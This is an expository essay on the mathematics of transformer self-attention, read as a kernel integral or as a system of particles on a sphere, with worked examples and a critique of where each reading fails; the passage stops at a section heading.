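# Self-attention read as a particle system or an integral operator, and where the reading fails

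## What does self-attention compute, and why compare it to particles or an integral?

Self-attention is how the elements of an input influence one another inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models. For each element, self-attention computes a weighted average over the input, and the network adds that average to the element's vector. The weights depend on the input, so the same trained network produces different weights for different sentences.

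Mathematicians compare this average to an integral and to a system of particles that pull on one another. A computer approximates an integral by adding up a function's values at many points, each multiplied by a weight, and the attention sum has the same form. In the particle comparison, each element's vector is a position in space, and attention sets the direction in which it moves at the next layer. Both comparisons appeal because the theory already exists. Numerical analysis has results on how fast a sum approaches an integral, and a large literature on interacting particles covers where such systems end up.

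### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are word pieces in a text or small patches in an image, and represents each one by a vector, a list of numbers. In the original transformer, built for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), each vector had 512 entries. In large language models it can have tens of thousands. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3), each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. Each part computes an update and adds it to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the starting vector and every update so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

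Attention uses three learned matrices, Q, K and V, to turn a token's vector x into a query Qx, a key Kx and a value Vx. To update token i, the network takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. It scales these dot products, exponentiates them and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. This operation, the softmax, gives positive weights that add up to one. The update is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot products by the square root of the key's dimension, because dot products of random vectors with many components tend to be large, which makes the softmax's gradients very small and slows training. In the mathematical literature, the scaling is written as multiplication by a number β, the inverse temperature. At β = 0 all tokens get equal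 weight, and as β grows the weight concentrates on the few tokens whose keys best match the query.

Several such computations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model had eight heads, each using 64 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues show that the usual way of combining heads, which is to concatenate their outputs and multiply by one more matrix, is equivalent to summing a separate contribution from each head. They also point out that choosing which tokens a head takes information from is separable from choosing what information it carries over. The attention weights determine the first, and the value and output matrices determine the second.

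The feed-forward part is a small two-step network that acts on each token separately. Layer normalisation rescales each vector to control its size. Vaswani and colleagues applied it after each addition, whereas GPT and LLaMA models apply it before attention (Rigollet, 2026, *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*). A common version divides the vector by its length and multiplies the result by a learned diagonal matrix. Without that matrix, every token lies on the unit sphere, which is why most of the particle theory is set there.

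Attention by itself doesn't use the order of the tokens, so shuffling them shuffles the outputs in the same way. Vaswani and colleagues therefore encoded each token's position by adding a pattern of sines and cosines to its starting vector. They found that a learned encoding worked about as well. Language models also need a causal mask so that they can't use the next word when predicting it. The mask sets the products with later tokens to minus infinity before the exponential, which makes the weights on those tokens zero.

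### Attention as a kernel average

For one head, all of this fits in a line. The output for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) V xⱼ / Σₗ k(xᵢ, xₗ), with k(x, y) = exp(β ⟨Qx, Ky⟩),

where the angle brackets denote the dot product. The function k is the kernel: it takes two points and returns the strength with which one counts in the update of the other. A causal mask shortens both sums to the tokens up to i, and everything else stays the same.

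"Kernel" has a broader meaning here than in much of machine learning. A kernel in the strict sense is symmetric, k(x, y) = k(y, x), and satisfies a positivity condition. The attention kernel generally has neither property, because Q and K are different matrices. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) explicitly uses the term in this broader sense.

If queries and keys are unit vectors, half the squared distance between them equals one minus their dot product. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) uses this identity to rewrite softmax attention as an average weighted by a Gaussian of width 1/√β, so a token counts for more the closer its key is to the query. The rewriting depends on the keys having equal length. When the lengths vary, a long key can receive substantial weight from distant queries, so it is no longer safe to describe attention as averaging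 over neighbours.

### Three tokens by hand

As an example, suppose three tokens are unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0°, 30° and 120°, Q, K and V are all the identity matrix, and β = 2. Each token's query, key and value then equal its vector. The calculation for the first token is as follows.

| Token | Angle | Dot product with token 1 | Exponential of twice the product | Weight | Weight times vector |
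|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 7.389 | 0.551 | (0.551, 0) |
| 2 | 30° | 0.866 | 5.652 | 0.422 | (0.365, 0.211) |
| 3 | 120° | −0.5 | 0.368 | 0.027 | (−0.014, 0.024) |
| Sum | | | 13.409 | 1 | (0.902, 0.235) |

The second token, 30° away, gets more than 0.4 of the weight, and the third gets almost none. With β = 10, the weights would be about 0.79, 0.21 and almost 0.

In the first reading, as a sum over positions, the table describes a function u that assigns a vector to each of the positions 1, 2 and 3. The weights 0.551, 0.422 and 0.027 form a probability distribution over the positions, and the output is the expected value of u under that distribution. *Continuum Attention for Neural Operators* (Calvello, Kovachki and colleagues, 2024) defines self-attention this way before moving to continuous domains. The result (0.902, 0.235) is the value of a new function at position 1, and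 the positions themselves do not change.

We can draw the three vectors as points on a circle. The average has a component of 0.902 along the first token's direction, which would only lengthen the vector, and normalisation removes it. This leaves a sideways component of about 0.2345 pointing towards the second token. Nine tenths of it comes from that token and the rest from the third. The same calculation turns the second token towards the first at a rate of 0.130 and the third towards both at 0.151, so all three points move closer together.

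Unlike gravity between two bodies, the pull between two tokens in softmax attention is not equal and opposite, even in this symmetric example. The first token gives the third a weight of 0.027, while the third gives the first 0.042. The weights differ because each token divides the same kernel value by its own total.

Turning the pull into motion requires an ordinary differential equation, which gives a point's velocity from its current location and the time, but leaves the path to be worked out. Euler's method approximates the path by computing the velocity, moving the point in a straight line for a short time Δt, and repeating. A transformer layer, with its "old vector plus update", has the form of one such step. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) makes the step explicit by adding Δt times the attention average and projecting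 the result back to the sphere. In the example, a step of Δt = 0.1 turns the first token by 1.2°, close to the 1.3° it turns along the continuous path. Adding the full average, Δt = 1, turns it by 7.0°, well short of what its initial speed of 13.4° per unit of time would suggest. A layer can therefore have the form of an Euler step without approximating the continuous path accurately.

### Where the comparisons come from

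The averaging formula is much older than transformers. In 1964 Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed estimating an unknown function at a point by averaging the observed values, with weights from a kernel that favours nearby observations. Statisticians call this kernel smoothing or kernel regression. In attention, the keys correspond to the observed locations, the values to the observations, and the query to the point where the function is estimated. The main difference is that a statistician chooses the kernel's shape and width, whereas training fits the attention kernel through Q and K.

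Image processing developed a similar formula separately. *A non-local algorithm for image denoising* (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2005) proposed replacing each noisy pixel with an average over all pixels in the image, however distant, weighted by how closely the patch around each one resembles the patch around the target. To save computation, the experiments searched only a window of 21 by 21 pixels, with patches of 7 by 7. On the standard test photograph "Lena", the mean square error was 68, against 110 to 129 for four local filters. The paper writes the method first as an integral over the image region, then as a sum over pixels. The integral suits a photograph because the scene continues between the pixels, and a better camera would sample it more finely. Attention keeps the formula, but a sentence may have nothing between its words for an integral to cover.

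In *Non-local Neural Networks*, Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017) defined a general non-local operation as a normalised sum over all positions of a pairwise function times a transformed feature. They noted that self-attention in transformers is the case where the pairwise function is the exponential of a query-key product. They also tried other pairwise functions in video classifiers, including a plain dot product divided by the number of positions, and the choice made little difference. They concluded that the gain came from summing over distant positions, and that the softmax was not essential for those tasks. This is some reason for caution about theories that depend on the exponential, although video classifiers from 2017 are very different from language models.

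Two years later Tsai and colleagues explicitly described transformer attention as a kernel smoother. They split it into a feature space, a kernel, a value function and a filter that selects the visible tokens and so accounts for masking. They used this split to classify existing variants of attention and build new ones. In their translation and sequence-prediction experiments, a symmetric kernel performed about as well as the usual asymmetric one.

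The particle comparison dates from the same year. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2019) treats the word vectors of a sentence as the starting positions of particles and the layers as successive moments. Attention is the interaction between particles, and the feed-forward part is a force on each particle alone. The paper states that a transformer is a numerical solver for such a system, alternating Euler steps for the two terms. This is true by definition, because the paper defines the interaction term as whatever the attention part computes, divided by the step size. Any network that adds updates to a running vector could be described as a solver in the same way. The comparison becomes informative once someone fixes a particular equation and proves something about its solutions, as *A Mathematical Perspective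 on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) does for particles on the sphere.

### Two readings with different limits

The two comparisons share a formula and disagree about what the coordinates are. In the integral reading, a token's index is the coordinate and its vector is the value of a function there. Calvello and colleagues replace the index i by a point s of a continuous region D, say an interval of time, and the attention sum by

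A(u)(s) = ∫ exp(⟨Qu(s), Ku(r)⟩) V u(r) dr / ∫ exp(⟨Qu(s), Ku(r)⟩) dr,

where both integrals run over r in D and the scaling is absorbed into the matrices. They prove that ordinary attention on randomly sampled points approaches this expression as the sample grows. The limit is one of resolution: the same function, measured at more and more places.

In the particle reading, each token's vector is its coordinate, depth is time, and the index is only a label. The basic limit takes more layers with smaller steps. A further limit lets the number of tokens go to infinity. For this limit, the theory replaces the list of tokens with their empirical measure μ, the distribution that puts an equal share of mass on each token's vector. In the example, μ has a third of its mass at each of 0°, 30° and 120°.

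The empirical measure also produces a second integral, which can be confused with that of Calvello and colleagues. Without a mask, the attention output at a vector x equals ∫ k(x, y) V y dμ(y) divided by ∫ k(x, y) dμ(y). This integral runs over the space of vectors, while theirs runs over the space of positions. It is exact for any number of tokens, since an integral against μ is just another notation for the average. In its literature review, *Measure Neural Mappings* (Baptista, Calvello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of limit, refining the grid on which a function is sampled and drawing more samples from a probability distribution, from the work on clustering, which mostly follows depth or time.

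The word "sphere" also means different things in the two readings. In *Attention on the Sphere* (2025), which uses the integral reading, the sphere is the surface on which the data lie, such as the globe for weather data. In the particle reading of Geshkovski and colleagues, the token vectors lie on a sphere in a space with as many dimensions as each vector has entries, and a token's position on that sphere does not represent its place in the sentence.

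Because the limits differ, one reading can fail while the other holds. A single attention layer applied to a finely sampled temperature record approximates a sensible integral, but it gives no long motion to study. A flow may describe a deep language model with a twelve-word prompt well if the model's updates are small and change gradually from layer to layer, but the integral reading fails because there are no positions between words and no reason for the vectors of adjacent words to resemble each other. Position encodings also enter the two readings differently. In the particle reading, an encoding added to the starting vector is part of the particle's initial location. In the variants that Tsai and colleagues write as a product of a content kernel and a position kernel, the particle must also carry a label that stays fixed as it moves. A causal mask also requires such a label.

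The readings can also be combined. *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* (2025) derives the whole architecture from a single integro-differential equation, in which attention is an integral and the layers come from solving the equation in discrete steps. Such a description has to justify approximating both position and depth as continuous.

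## Is the attention sum really an approximation to an integral?

The attention sum approximates an integral when the tokens are samples of a function that also has values between the sample points. Temperature records and fluid simulations meet this condition, and for them a theorem supports the approximation and researchers have measured its errors. Text doesn't meet the condition, so most of the theory doesn't apply to it.

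### The continuum operator and its theorem

Calvello and colleagues define a continuum attention operator on a bounded region D. Its output at a point x, written A(u)(x), is the expected value of Vu(y) when y is drawn from D with probability density proportional to exp⟨Qu(x), Ku(y)⟩. Their theorem compares A(u)(x) with A_N(u)(x), the ordinary attention sum over N points drawn independently and uniformly from D.

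For any compact set B of continuous functions, as N grows,

sup over u in B of E [ max over x of |A(u)(x) − A_N(u)(x)| ] → 0,

where E averages over the random draws. Here "compact" means roughly that the functions in B share a bound on their size and a limit on how abruptly they can vary. Some such condition is necessary. If B contained ever faster oscillations, then for any number of points some function in B would do most of its moving between them.

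The proof treats softmax as a ratio of two estimated integrals. Each estimate is the average of the integrand over the sample points, multiplied by the size of D. The size of D and the number of points cancel in the ratio, so attention can be computed without either. However, a ratio of two unbiased estimates is slightly biased, and it can be badly wrong if the estimated denominator is too small.

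To rule that out, the proof uses a lower bound on the exponentials. If every query-key product lies between −L and L and no value vector is longer than 1, the bound on the root-mean-square error over x is 2e⁴ᴸ/√N for each component of the output. For L = 1 that is 109/√N. For L = 5 it is almost 10⁹/√N, so N would have to reach about 10¹⁸ before the bound fell below 1, the largest value the output can take. The true error is usually far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the theorem is informative at practical sample sizes only if the query-key products are small.

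### An example, with even and uneven sampling

Take u(y) = y on the interval from 0 to 1, set Q, K and V to 1, and compute the output at x = 1. The exact value is

∫ y eʸ dy / ∫ eʸ dy = 1/(e − 1) ≈ 0.582.

The attention sum gives 0.561 with two points at 0.25 and 0.75, the midpoints of the two halves, and 0.577 with four midpoints. Halving the spacing cuts the error to a quarter, from 0.021 to 0.005, which is the usual second-order behaviour of the midpoint rule. Random points are less efficient, and cutting their typical error to a quarter takes sixteen times as many points.

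Suppose two points lie in the left half and six in the right, each at the midpoint of its own small cell. Ordinary attention counts every point equally, so the right half's influence relative to the left is three times what it should be.

| Sample points | Each point counts equally | Each point weighted by its cell length |
|---|---|---|
| 2, evenly spaced | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| 4, evenly spaced | 0.577 | 0.577 |
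| 2 in the left half, 6 in the right | 0.685 | 0.580 |
| Infinitely many, in the same 1:3 ratio | 0.687 | 0.582 |

Adding more points doesn't correct the middle column, because the sum converges to an integral in which the right half has triple density. *ISLA* (2026) makes the same criticism of existing transformer models for physical simulation: their sums carry no measure, so their limit depends on how densely the points are placed.

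The remedy is to multiply each exponential by the length, area or volume that its point represents. *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning* (2025) notes that these quadrature weights must appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax, and that on a regular grid they cancel and leave standard attention. In code this takes one extra addition, because adding log w to the query-key product multiplies its exponential by the weight w. Calvello and colleagues use a trapezoidal version for irregularly sampled data.

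The bias also shows up in practice. *SCANO* (2026), which models heat in three-dimensional objects, reports a test with a fixed kernel and no training. Area weighting converged at second order on every mesh, while the error with count weighting stopped falling at the predicted level. The paper also compares models trained with each weighting. On a mesh with the dense and sparse regions reversed, count weighting roughly tripled the error. On the training mesh, it raised the error by about a quarter for one sampling method and barely changed it for the other. A network can apparently learn to compensate for the uneven mesh it trains on, so ordinary test scores may hide the problem. In *Intrinsic and Triangulation-Agnostic Attention* (2026), a network with weighted attention recovered a signal on a heavily re-triangulated surface, while one with ordinary attention failed.

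Correcting the attention layer may not be enough. *QuadNorm* (2026) finds the same flaw in normalisation layers that average over grid points.

*Does Transolver really need a Transformer?* (2026) reports a more reassuring figure for a kind of attention that first pools mesh points into a few groups. The discretisation error, measured by subsampling, was at most 0.18%, which is negligible next to the effects of changing the architecture. However, a random subsample keeps the relative density of the original mesh, so this test mostly measures the noise from having fewer points and wouldn't reveal the bias in the table.

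### Physical fields

The integral reading fits best in operator learning, where a network learns to turn one function into another, for example the permeability of a rock into the pressure of the fluid flowing through it. Cao (2021), in *Choose a Transformer*, was the first to use self-attention for this. Cao removed the softmax, leaving the product Q(KᵀV)/n, where Q, K and V now stand for the matrices of queries, keys and values at n grid points. The factor 1/n has to be explicit because, without the softmax, there is no ratio in which the grid size could cancel. Removing the softmax also makes it possible to multiply the keys and values first, so that the amount of computation grows linearly with the number of points. *Transformer for Partial Differential Equations' Operator Learning* (2022) describes Cao's two variants of attention as numerical quadrature for two different integrals.

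Cao proved that softmax is "sufficient but not necessary" for approximating operators. Kovachki and colleagues later included attention in a general theory of neural operators, which are networks built from learned integrals so that the same weights work on any grid.

Calvello and colleagues tested their version on the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection with three variables. The network received the path of one variable and the starting values of the other two, and had to reconstruct the other two paths. After training on 8,000 trajectories, its median error was below 1% and its worst was just under 10%. In related experiments, they changed the time step at test time without retraining, and also tried a time grid whose two halves had different spacing. The error was larger on the uneven grid but still small.

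On a problem of flow through porous rock, at a resolution of 64 by 64, the transformer had a median error of 0.53% with about 0.6 million parameters. A Fourier neural operator, a standard alternative that learns its integrals through frequencies, had a median error of 0.57% with 11 million parameters.

Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test of resolution in *Functional Attention*. They trained models of a one-dimensional fluid equation on 2,048 grid points and ran them on 8,192. The errors were 0.118% for Cao's transformer, 0.120% for the Fourier neural operator, 0.124% for Transolver (a more recent attention model) and 0.108% for their own method. The attention models carried over to a grid four times finer, but so did the Fourier neural operator, which has no attention. The result supports treating the data as a function, but doesn't favor attention in particular. In the experiments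 of Calvello and colleagues, changing the resolution affected the Fourier model less than their patch-based transformers.

Patches pose a separate problem because a standard vision transformer flattens each patch of pixels into a vector, and its input matrix works only for a fixed number of pixels per patch. Calvello and colleagues had to replace that step with another learned integral to make the model independent of resolution.

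They also prove that transformer neural operators are universal, meaning that for any continuous operator, some choice of weights approximates it as closely as one likes on a compact set of inputs. I would expect the proof to use the attention kernel, but it doesn't.

The proof sets Q and K to zero, which turns attention into a plain average over the region, and relies on the feed-forward parts for everything else. Universality therefore doesn't show that the exponential kernel matters.

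Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that a trained model can learn a physically meaningful integral in *Can Data-Driven Dynamics Reveal Hidden Physics?*. They trained several networks to predict how a wave spreads, then differentiated each output with respect to the input at every location. For the wave equation, the correct answer can be derived by hand and has an arc-shaped pattern. Cao's transformer reproduced the arcs well, with a prediction error of 3.00%. The Fourier model had a lower error, 2.77%, but a visibly noisier pattern. A convolutional network also did well, and Cao's transformer has no softmax, so this again supports learned spatial operators in general rather than softmax attention in particular.

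### Larger domains

Adding points within a region improves the estimate without changing the integral, but enlarging the region changes the integral itself. In the worked example, extending the interval from [0, 1] to [0, 2] changes the exact output at x = 1 from 0.582 to 1.313, even though u is the same on [0, 1].

This matters to engineers who want to train on small simulations and predict large ones. De Villeroché, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Zero-shot generalization of transformer neural operators to larger domains*, using rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions so that their product depends on the displacement between them. Because rotations repeat, a displacement longer than any in training can look like a short one. To prevent this, they subtract from each query-key product a term that grows exponentially with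 distance, which in effect cuts the kernel off at about the size of the training region.

| Test (error in %) | Size relative to training, per dimension | Rotary encoding alone | With the distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow water, change in velocity | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| | 10 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
| Chemical reaction and diffusion, change in first concentration | 1 | 31 | 29 |
| | 10 | 386 | 27 |
| Wind among buildings, velocity in the built-up area | 1 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
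| | 5 | 33.0 | 16.7 |

The errors in the chemical test are high throughout, partly because the predicted quantities are small on average. In the wind test the distance term helps, but the error still nearly quadruples, which de Villeroché and colleagues attribute to flow patterns that don't occur in the smaller training cases. They also point out that the true physics may involve interactions over distances longer than the training region, which a kernel cut off at that length will miss. Theorems about refining a grid don't cover any of these problems.

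### The whole transformer as one equation

*A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers*, by Tai, Liu, Li and Chan, makes a much stronger claim: that the full transformer block, and not only its attention sum, discretises a continuous equation. The unknown is a function u(x, y, t), where x is the token index, y is the position of an entry within the token's vector, and t is depth. All three are continuous. The equation is

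∂u/∂t = ∫ γ(x, x′) V(x′, y) dx′ + ∂I₁(u) + Σⱼ [ ∫ Wⱼ(y′, y) u(x, y′) dy′ + bⱼ(x) ] + ∂I₂(u).

The first term is attention, with γ as the softmax density and V as the value function. The sum over j contains the linear maps of the feed-forward part. The terms ∂I₁ and ∂I₂ impose constraints. I₁ is zero for functions whose mean and variance over y have prescribed values, and infinite for all others. I₂ is zero for nonnegative functions and infinite for all others.

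To solve the equation, the paper uses operator splitting, a standard method that advances the solution under one term at a time. With two feed-forward layers, a time step has six substeps:

1. Add the attention integral to u.
2. Replace the result with the nearest function that has the prescribed mean and variance.
3. Apply a linear map and replace the result with the nearest non-negative function.
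4. Apply another linear map.
5. Average the result with the function from substep 2.
6. Impose the mean and variance again.

The second substep is layer normalisation. It finds the nearest function with a given mean and variance by subtracting the current mean, dividing by the current standard deviation, and rescaling. The nearest non-negative function keeps the positive values and sets the negative ones to zero, which is the ReLU, the nonlinearity in the original feed-forward part. The averaging in substep 5 acts as the residual connection. A transformer adds instead of averaging, but the normalisation that follows removes the factor of one half.

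The description of normalisation and ReLU as projections is correct and rather neat, but it is less clear what recovering the architecture proves. A numerical scheme approximates an equation if its output approaches the equation's solution as the steps shrink. Tai and colleagues set every step to 1, in depth, along the token index and along the vector entries. They give no theorem about smaller steps, and they leave to future work a rigorous analysis of whether the equation is well-posed, which includes whether it has a solution.

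The constraint terms make sense only for functions that satisfy both constraints, so a solution would have to be non-negative at every depth. But token vectors in a transformer have many negative entries, because the ReLU acts only inside the feed-forward part. If the prescribed mean is zero and the variance is positive, no function satisfies both constraints.

The choice of scheme also depends a good deal on knowing the transformer's architecture in advance. Tai and colleagues say they chose sequential splitting partly because parallel splitting would not directly recover the transformer's order of operations. The averaging substep corresponds to no term in the equation, and the normalisation term appears once in the equation but twice in the scheme. Both are common numerical techniques, as they point out, but someone who started from the equation alone would have no particular reason to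 arrive at this network. The match is also not quite exact, because their linear maps keep the vector length fixed, whereas the original transformer expands each vector from 512 to 2,048 entries inside the feed-forward part.

The continuous feature index is the strangest part, because neighbouring entries of a token vector have no special relationship for a continuous function to express. If the entries of every token vector are shuffled, and the weight matrices are shuffled to match, the network computes the same thing. For multi-head attention, the paper also introduces a continuous head index and recovers the usual sum over heads by taking steps of 1, a method that would turn any sum into an integral.

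The equation might still suggest new architectures, for example through other splitting schemes, and those could be tested on their merits. But it mostly restates what existing transformers compute and does little to explain why they work.

### Sentences have no finer grid

Tai and colleagues illustrate their variables with the sentence "Life is like a boat", whose five words become the rows of a 5 by 512 matrix, and they regard that matrix as samples of a continuous function. Infinitely many curves with different integrals pass through these five vectors, and nothing in the sentence determines which one to use. The worked example did not have this problem because it started with the function u(y) = y and took the sample points from it.

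A recording of someone reading the sentence aloud, by contrast, is a function of time. A higher sampling rate gives a better record of the same sound, so it should hardly change a model's output. The written sentence can't be refined in this way. Adding a token between "is" and "like" might give "Life is not like a boat", a new input with the opposite meaning, and a good language model should respond to it very differently.

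Duplicating every token is the only insertion that reliably leaves the attention average unchanged. Without a causal mask or position encodings, each copy gets half the original token's weight, so the output stays the same. This amounts to sampling a step function more finely, and it adds no information. A mask or position encodings generally break even this invariance.

Lengthening a text is more like enlarging the domain than refining the grid. Tai and colleagues construct it this way, making the domain as long as the number of tokens. The relevant physics results are therefore those in the table of enlarged domains, where unmodified attention did badly, rather than the successful tests of resolution. A later section discusses how attention should change with context length.

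The sampling assumptions fail as well. The theorem of Calvello and colleagues assumes points drawn independently and uniformly from a region, but a writer chooses each word in light of the others. Dependence alone wouldn't rule out a limit, since averages over dependent samples often converge too. But for text the natural limit would be an average over the distribution of token vectors. This is the mean-field limit discussed in the next section, and it is a different integral from the one over positions.

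Supporters of the integral reading sometimes acknowledge the gap. *A Mathematical Explanation of Transformers* says that language data often lack explicit spatial structure, and Xiao and colleagues list natural language among the domains with "less direct function-space interpretations".

### When one token takes most of the weight

Even when there is an actual function to sample, a weighted average over N points can behave like an average over far fewer. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, 1/Σp², where the p are the weights. It equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when one token has all the weight.

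In the worked example, the weights vary only by a factor of e, and the effective sample size is about 92% of the number of points. Multiplying the query-key products by an inverse temperature β changes that fraction to (2/β) tanh(β/2) when the grid is fine. At β = 100 the fraction is 2%, so a grid of several hundred points has an effective sample size of only a handful. The integral still exists, but approximating it requires a finer grid as the kernel becomes sharper.

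An attention head might give 0.95 of its weight to one token and spread the rest evenly over 999 others. Its effective sample size would be 1.1, and would still be 1.1 with 99,999 others. A limit theorem for large N is of little use for such a head, because the output is essentially one value vector, and replacing that token would change it almost completely. Concentrating on a single token is the right behavior if the head is used to find the one name that a pronoun refers to. But the description as a sampled integral fails, since it relies on no single sample mattering much.

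How often this objection applies depends on the model. It does not apply to heads that spread their weight over hundreds of tokens, but treating their sums as approximate integrals is still a problem because there is nothing between one word and the next.

### An operator for every length

A defender of the operator view can reply that the view doesn't need a refinement limit. Calvello and colleagues start from the definition for finite sequences, and their patch-based models keep a discrete index throughout. On this view, attention maps one function on the positions 1 to N to another, and the same matrices Q, K and V define that map for every N.

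This reply is correct, but some useful facts still hold. For instance, the output is always an average of the value vectors, so it can never be longer than the longest of them. This holds exactly for any number of tokens and requires no continuity.

But if we accept this reply and treat the sum as the definition, it approximates nothing. The comparison with numerical integration then no longer gives us an error to estimate, a rate of convergence, or a reason to expect that a model trained on sequences of one length will behave well at another.

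## How does a stack of layers become a system of moving particles?

To describe tokens as moving particles, we have to assume how a token would travel from one layer to the next, because the network defines nothing in between. Most of the theory's content depends on this assumption. The particle reading needs no similar assumption between one word and the next, because it treats a token's place in the sentence as a label.

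### From a layer to an equation of motion

A residual layer, x → x + f(x), has the form of an Euler step, x → x + γF(x, t), for the equation dx/dt = F(x, t). The network does not determine the step size γ. If γ = 1 and F = f, the two formulas coincide, and a 96-layer network runs from time 0 to time 96. They also coincide if γ = 1/96 and F = 96f, but the network then runs from time 0 to time 1, at 96 times the speed.

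For n tokens, Lu and colleagues write the velocity as a sum of two terms:

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ; x₁, …, xₙ; t) + G(xᵢ, t).

F is the interaction between tokens through attention, with one term for each head. G is the feed-forward part, which moves each token like a current, regardless of where the other tokens are. Lu and colleagues call F diffusion and G convection. The name "diffusion" is confusing because diffusion normally spreads particles out, while attention often draws them together.

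A transformer layer applies the two terms in turn, with the feed-forward part starting from wherever attention has left the token:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + γF(xᵢ; x₁, …, xₙ; t), and then xᵢ ← x̃ᵢ + γG(x̃ᵢ, t).

Numerical analysts call this alternation Lie–Trotter splitting, and its error in each step is of order γ². For example, in one dimension with F = 0.5x and G = 0.5x, starting from x = 1, the exact solution after one unit of time is e ≈ 2.72. A single split step gives 2.25, and a single Euler step with both terms together gives 2. With ten steps of 0.1, splitting gives 2.65 and Euler gives 2.59. Whether the terms act together or in turn therefore matters a good deal when γ = 1 and much less when the steps are small. Lu and colleagues used this kind of error analysis to propose the Macaron architecture, which orders the sublayers differently and is discussed in a later section.

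A network can have this form without resembling a flow. For example, a layer that flips the sign of a number, x → −x, is an Euler step of size one for dx/dt = −2x. Over one unit of time, the equation's exact solution shrinks x to about 0.135x but keeps its sign.

So any predictions have to come from added assumptions. For example, if the steps are small and the velocity varies smoothly in space, two unmasked tokens at different points can't reach the same point at any finite depth, because distinct solutions of the resulting differential equation never meet, though a single layer with a large step can merge them.

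### Putting the tokens on a sphere

Suppose that x has length one, and that a layer adds a small multiple Δt of some update a and then rescales the result to length one. To first order in Δt,

(x + Δt a) / |x + Δt a| ≈ x + Δt (a − ⟨x, a⟩x).

The term in brackets is a minus its component along x. This is the projection of a onto the plane tangent to the sphere at x, written Pₓa. As Δt shrinks, the add-and-rescale step becomes motion along the surface with velocity Pₓa.

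Geshkovski and colleagues combine this with attention and, for most of their analysis, set Q, K and V to the identity. That gives the normalised sphere model:

dxᵢ/dt = P_{xᵢ} [ Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ / Σₗ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xₗ⟩) ].

The unnormalised sphere model has the number of tokens in place of the softmax denominator:

dxᵢ/dt = P_{xᵢ} [ (1/n) Σⱼ exp(β⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩) xⱼ ].

"Normalised" here refers to the softmax. Both models keep every vector at length one. Mathematicians use the unnormalised model as a stand-in because it is easier to analyse.

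Both leave out, among other things, the feed-forward part, the mask, any change in the weights from layer to layer, and the learned diagonal matrix that follows the rescaling. Geshkovski and colleagues defend leaving out the diagonal matrix with a measurement on ALBERT XLarge v2, a language model that reuses one set of weights in every layer. The entries of its diagonal matrix average 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.008, so the matrix is almost a multiple of the identity. This supports the omission for ALBERT, but it may not hold for other models, since most don't reuse weights this way.

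GPT and LLaMA models normalise only the copy of the vector that attention reads, so the residual stream itself can grow. If its length is ρ, an update a turns its direction x at the rate Pₓa/ρ. The same update therefore turns a long vector more slowly than a short one, which doesn't happen in the sphere models.

### What kind of force attention is

Attention sets a token's velocity directly, whereas a force in Newton's mechanics sets a particle's acceleration. Tokens therefore have no momentum and stop as soon as the pull on them vanishes, like beads in thick honey. A token's current vector doesn't include its previous velocity, and the next layer can compute its update without it.

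When V is the identity, normalisation makes attention an attraction in the ordinary sense. Without normalisation, token j pushes token i in the direction of the vector xⱼ, which generally differs from the direction from xᵢ to xⱼ. A token on its own attends only to itself, so dx/dt = x and its vector grows exponentially. On the sphere, the projection removes this outward push, and what remains of xⱼ points along the shortest arc from xᵢ to xⱼ. If V is minus the identity, the tokens repel each other, and a V that contains a rotation can move them sideways.

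Geshkovski and colleagues compare the model to Krause's model of opinion dynamics, in which each person's opinion moves towards a weighted average of the others' opinions. Krause's weights depend on the distance between opinions and also add up to one for each person.

The softmax denominator makes the pull between two tokens depend on every other token, whereas the gravitational pull between two planets is the same whether or not a third is nearby. In the three-token example from the first section, with β = 2 and tokens at 0°, 30° and 120°, the second token turns the first at a rate of 0.211. Moving only the third token, from 120° to 0°, reduces that rate to 0.138. In the unnormalised model, the rate is 0.942 in both cases.

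The denominator is also why the pulls in this example aren't equal and opposite. The table shows how fast the three tokens turn in each model, in radians per unit of time. Positive numbers mean motion towards larger angles.

| Token | Angle | Normalised model | Unnormalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0.23 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 30° | −0.13 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 120° | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| Sum | | −0.05 | 0 |

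In the unnormalised model the pulls cancel in pairs, so the average angle never changes. In the normalised model they don't cancel, and the group drifts towards smaller angles without any external force. With learned matrices, the pulls generally don't cancel in the unnormalised model either, because the product of i's query with j's key differs from the product of j's query with i's key.

In exchange, the denominator limits the particles' speeds, because an average of value vectors is never longer than the longest of them. Without it, speeds can grow exponentially with the square of the longest token vector's length.

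Softmax fixes the total weight each token receives from all tokens, including itself, but not the total it gives. In *Sinkformers*, Sander, Ablin and colleagues (2021) measured these outgoing totals in three models, one each for translation, handwritten digits and three-dimensional shapes. Most of the totals moved close to one during training. Trained attention can apparently be more balanced than its formula requires, at least in small models. But equal totals don't imply that the pulls between each pair of tokens are equal and opposite. The next section discusses whether forces that aren't equal and opposite can still follow the gradient of an energy.

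### Letting the number of tokens grow

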